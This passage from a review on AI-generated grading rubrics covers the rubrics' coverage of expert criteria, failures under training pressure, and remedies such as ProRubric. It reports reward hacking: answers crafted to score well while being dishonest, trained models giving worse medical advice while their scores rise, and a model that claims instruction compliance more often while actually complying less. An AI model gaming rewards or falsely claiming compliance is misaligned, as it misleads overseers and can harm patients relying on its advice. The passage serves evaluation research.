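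Liu and Wang compared ReVeR's rubrics with ones that experts had written for the same prompts. For chat prompts, ReVeR's rubrics included 31 percent of the experts' criteria, and 37.5 percent of ReVeR's criteria matched one of the experts'. For prompts with explicit instructions, the figures were 47 and 48 percent. ReVeR's rubrics matched the experts' more closely than those of the two earlier systems tested. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, since experts leave things out too.

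Further training made the rubrics worse while making the verdicts slightly better. It rewarded the rubric writer whenever its rubric led the judge to the answer people preferred. Average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 percent, but on prompts with explicit instructions, the share of expert criteria included in the rubrics fell from 47 to 39 percent. A benchmark that measured only verdicts would have missed this drop. The rubric writer received no reward when two answers tied, and graded principles break more ties than hard rules do. It began to replace requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish with general qualities such as accuracy.

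Poor criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a study in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6 to 42.9 percent when it used carelessly generated rubrics. In another study, replacing generated rubrics with human ones raised accuracy on difficult pairs by an average of 27 percent. The generated rubrics tended to cover format and length and to omit unstated requirements, such as safety. Even good criteria may suit some subjects badly. The survey also cites a test on legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while direct comparisons of answers reached 0.91.

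Wording and format also matter. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Jev the same texts as options to choose from and as levels on a scale. On one set of dialogue replies, its accuracy was 56 percent with the options and 67 percent with the scale. The survey also describes research in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9 percent while overall benchmark results barely changed. A developer who rewords a criterion about doses should retest it on medical summaries, because a general benchmark might not show the damage.

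### Rubrics that reward worse answers

Training puts more pressure on a rubric than ordinary use does, because the language model learns to do whatever earns points. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well generated rubrics withstand this pressure on 150 tasks. Each task's question calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents do not support, so an honest answer has to acknowledge the lack of support. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for these tasks, and another model then wrote an answer designed to score well under each rubric. A judge scored this answer alongside an honest one, and a verifier checked the designed answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. The rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

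Between 8 and 26 percent of the rubrics failed, depending on which model wrote them. In one case, the documents contained no trials of whether a drug prevents an infection, but the rubric gave full credit for stating the probability as 0.0 percent. The dishonest answer that gave this figure scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge had applied the rubric correctly, so checking its verdicts one by one would not have revealed the rubric's fault.

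The exact failure rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues changed only the verifier, keeping the same 45 rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33, 67 or 76 percent. These were harder tasks, chosen because other rubrics had already failed on them, but the spread shows how much the rate depends on the verifier.

The researchers added an instruction to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence. On the 45 hard tasks, the failure rate fell from 36 to 22 percent for the best model, from 42 to 36 percent for another and from 67 to 49 percent for a third. Only the third model's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. Rubrics based on the list of permitted and prohibited claims never failed, but writing such a list requires someone to work out the honest answer first.

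A rubric can also fail when every criterion is reasonable, because points from easy criteria can make up for missing an important one when the scores are summed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this in medical advice. After training on a weighted sum, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a case about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Training for answers 42 percent shorter gave almost the same score on the physicians' criteria, 27.1, so length alone did not cause the drop.

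The study's remedy, ProRubric, groups criteria that belong together and gives credit for a group only if all of them are met. Suppose a rubric for summaries of a medicine leaflet gives 3 points for the dose, 2 for how often to take the medicine, and 4 for general advice. A summary with everything except the correct dose gets 6 points, while one with only the dose and the frequency gets 5. If the dose and the frequency form one group, the first summary gets only the 4 points for advice, and the second still gets 5. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its credit if, for example, following the answer would delay urgent care.

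Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so extra material continues to raise the score.

Developers can look for this weakness before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited existing answers and recorded how the summed reward changed, much as He and colleagues did with scalar reward models. Removing the key advice lowered the reward by less than one point out of 100, while mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by about seven.

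ReVeR's programs address a different weakness, which is that a judge may accept an answer's claim to have followed the instructions. Liu and Wang found that a language model trained with Rubric-ARM's rewards made such claims far more often than before, while its actual compliance fell. A program's word count does not depend on these claims. For criteria that a program can't check, a judge could commit to its evidence before scoring, as in Proof-Before-Preference. A separate list of important issues, like the one in DeCert, could expose gaps in the rubric.

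Some remedies make the rubric harder to audit. ProRubric's judge returns one verdict for each group, so an auditor may learn that a summary failed on "how to take the medicine" without learning whether the dose or the frequency was wrong. In the medical experiment, having the judge read all the original criteria and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric, at 36.7, but it leaves an auditor no sum to check.
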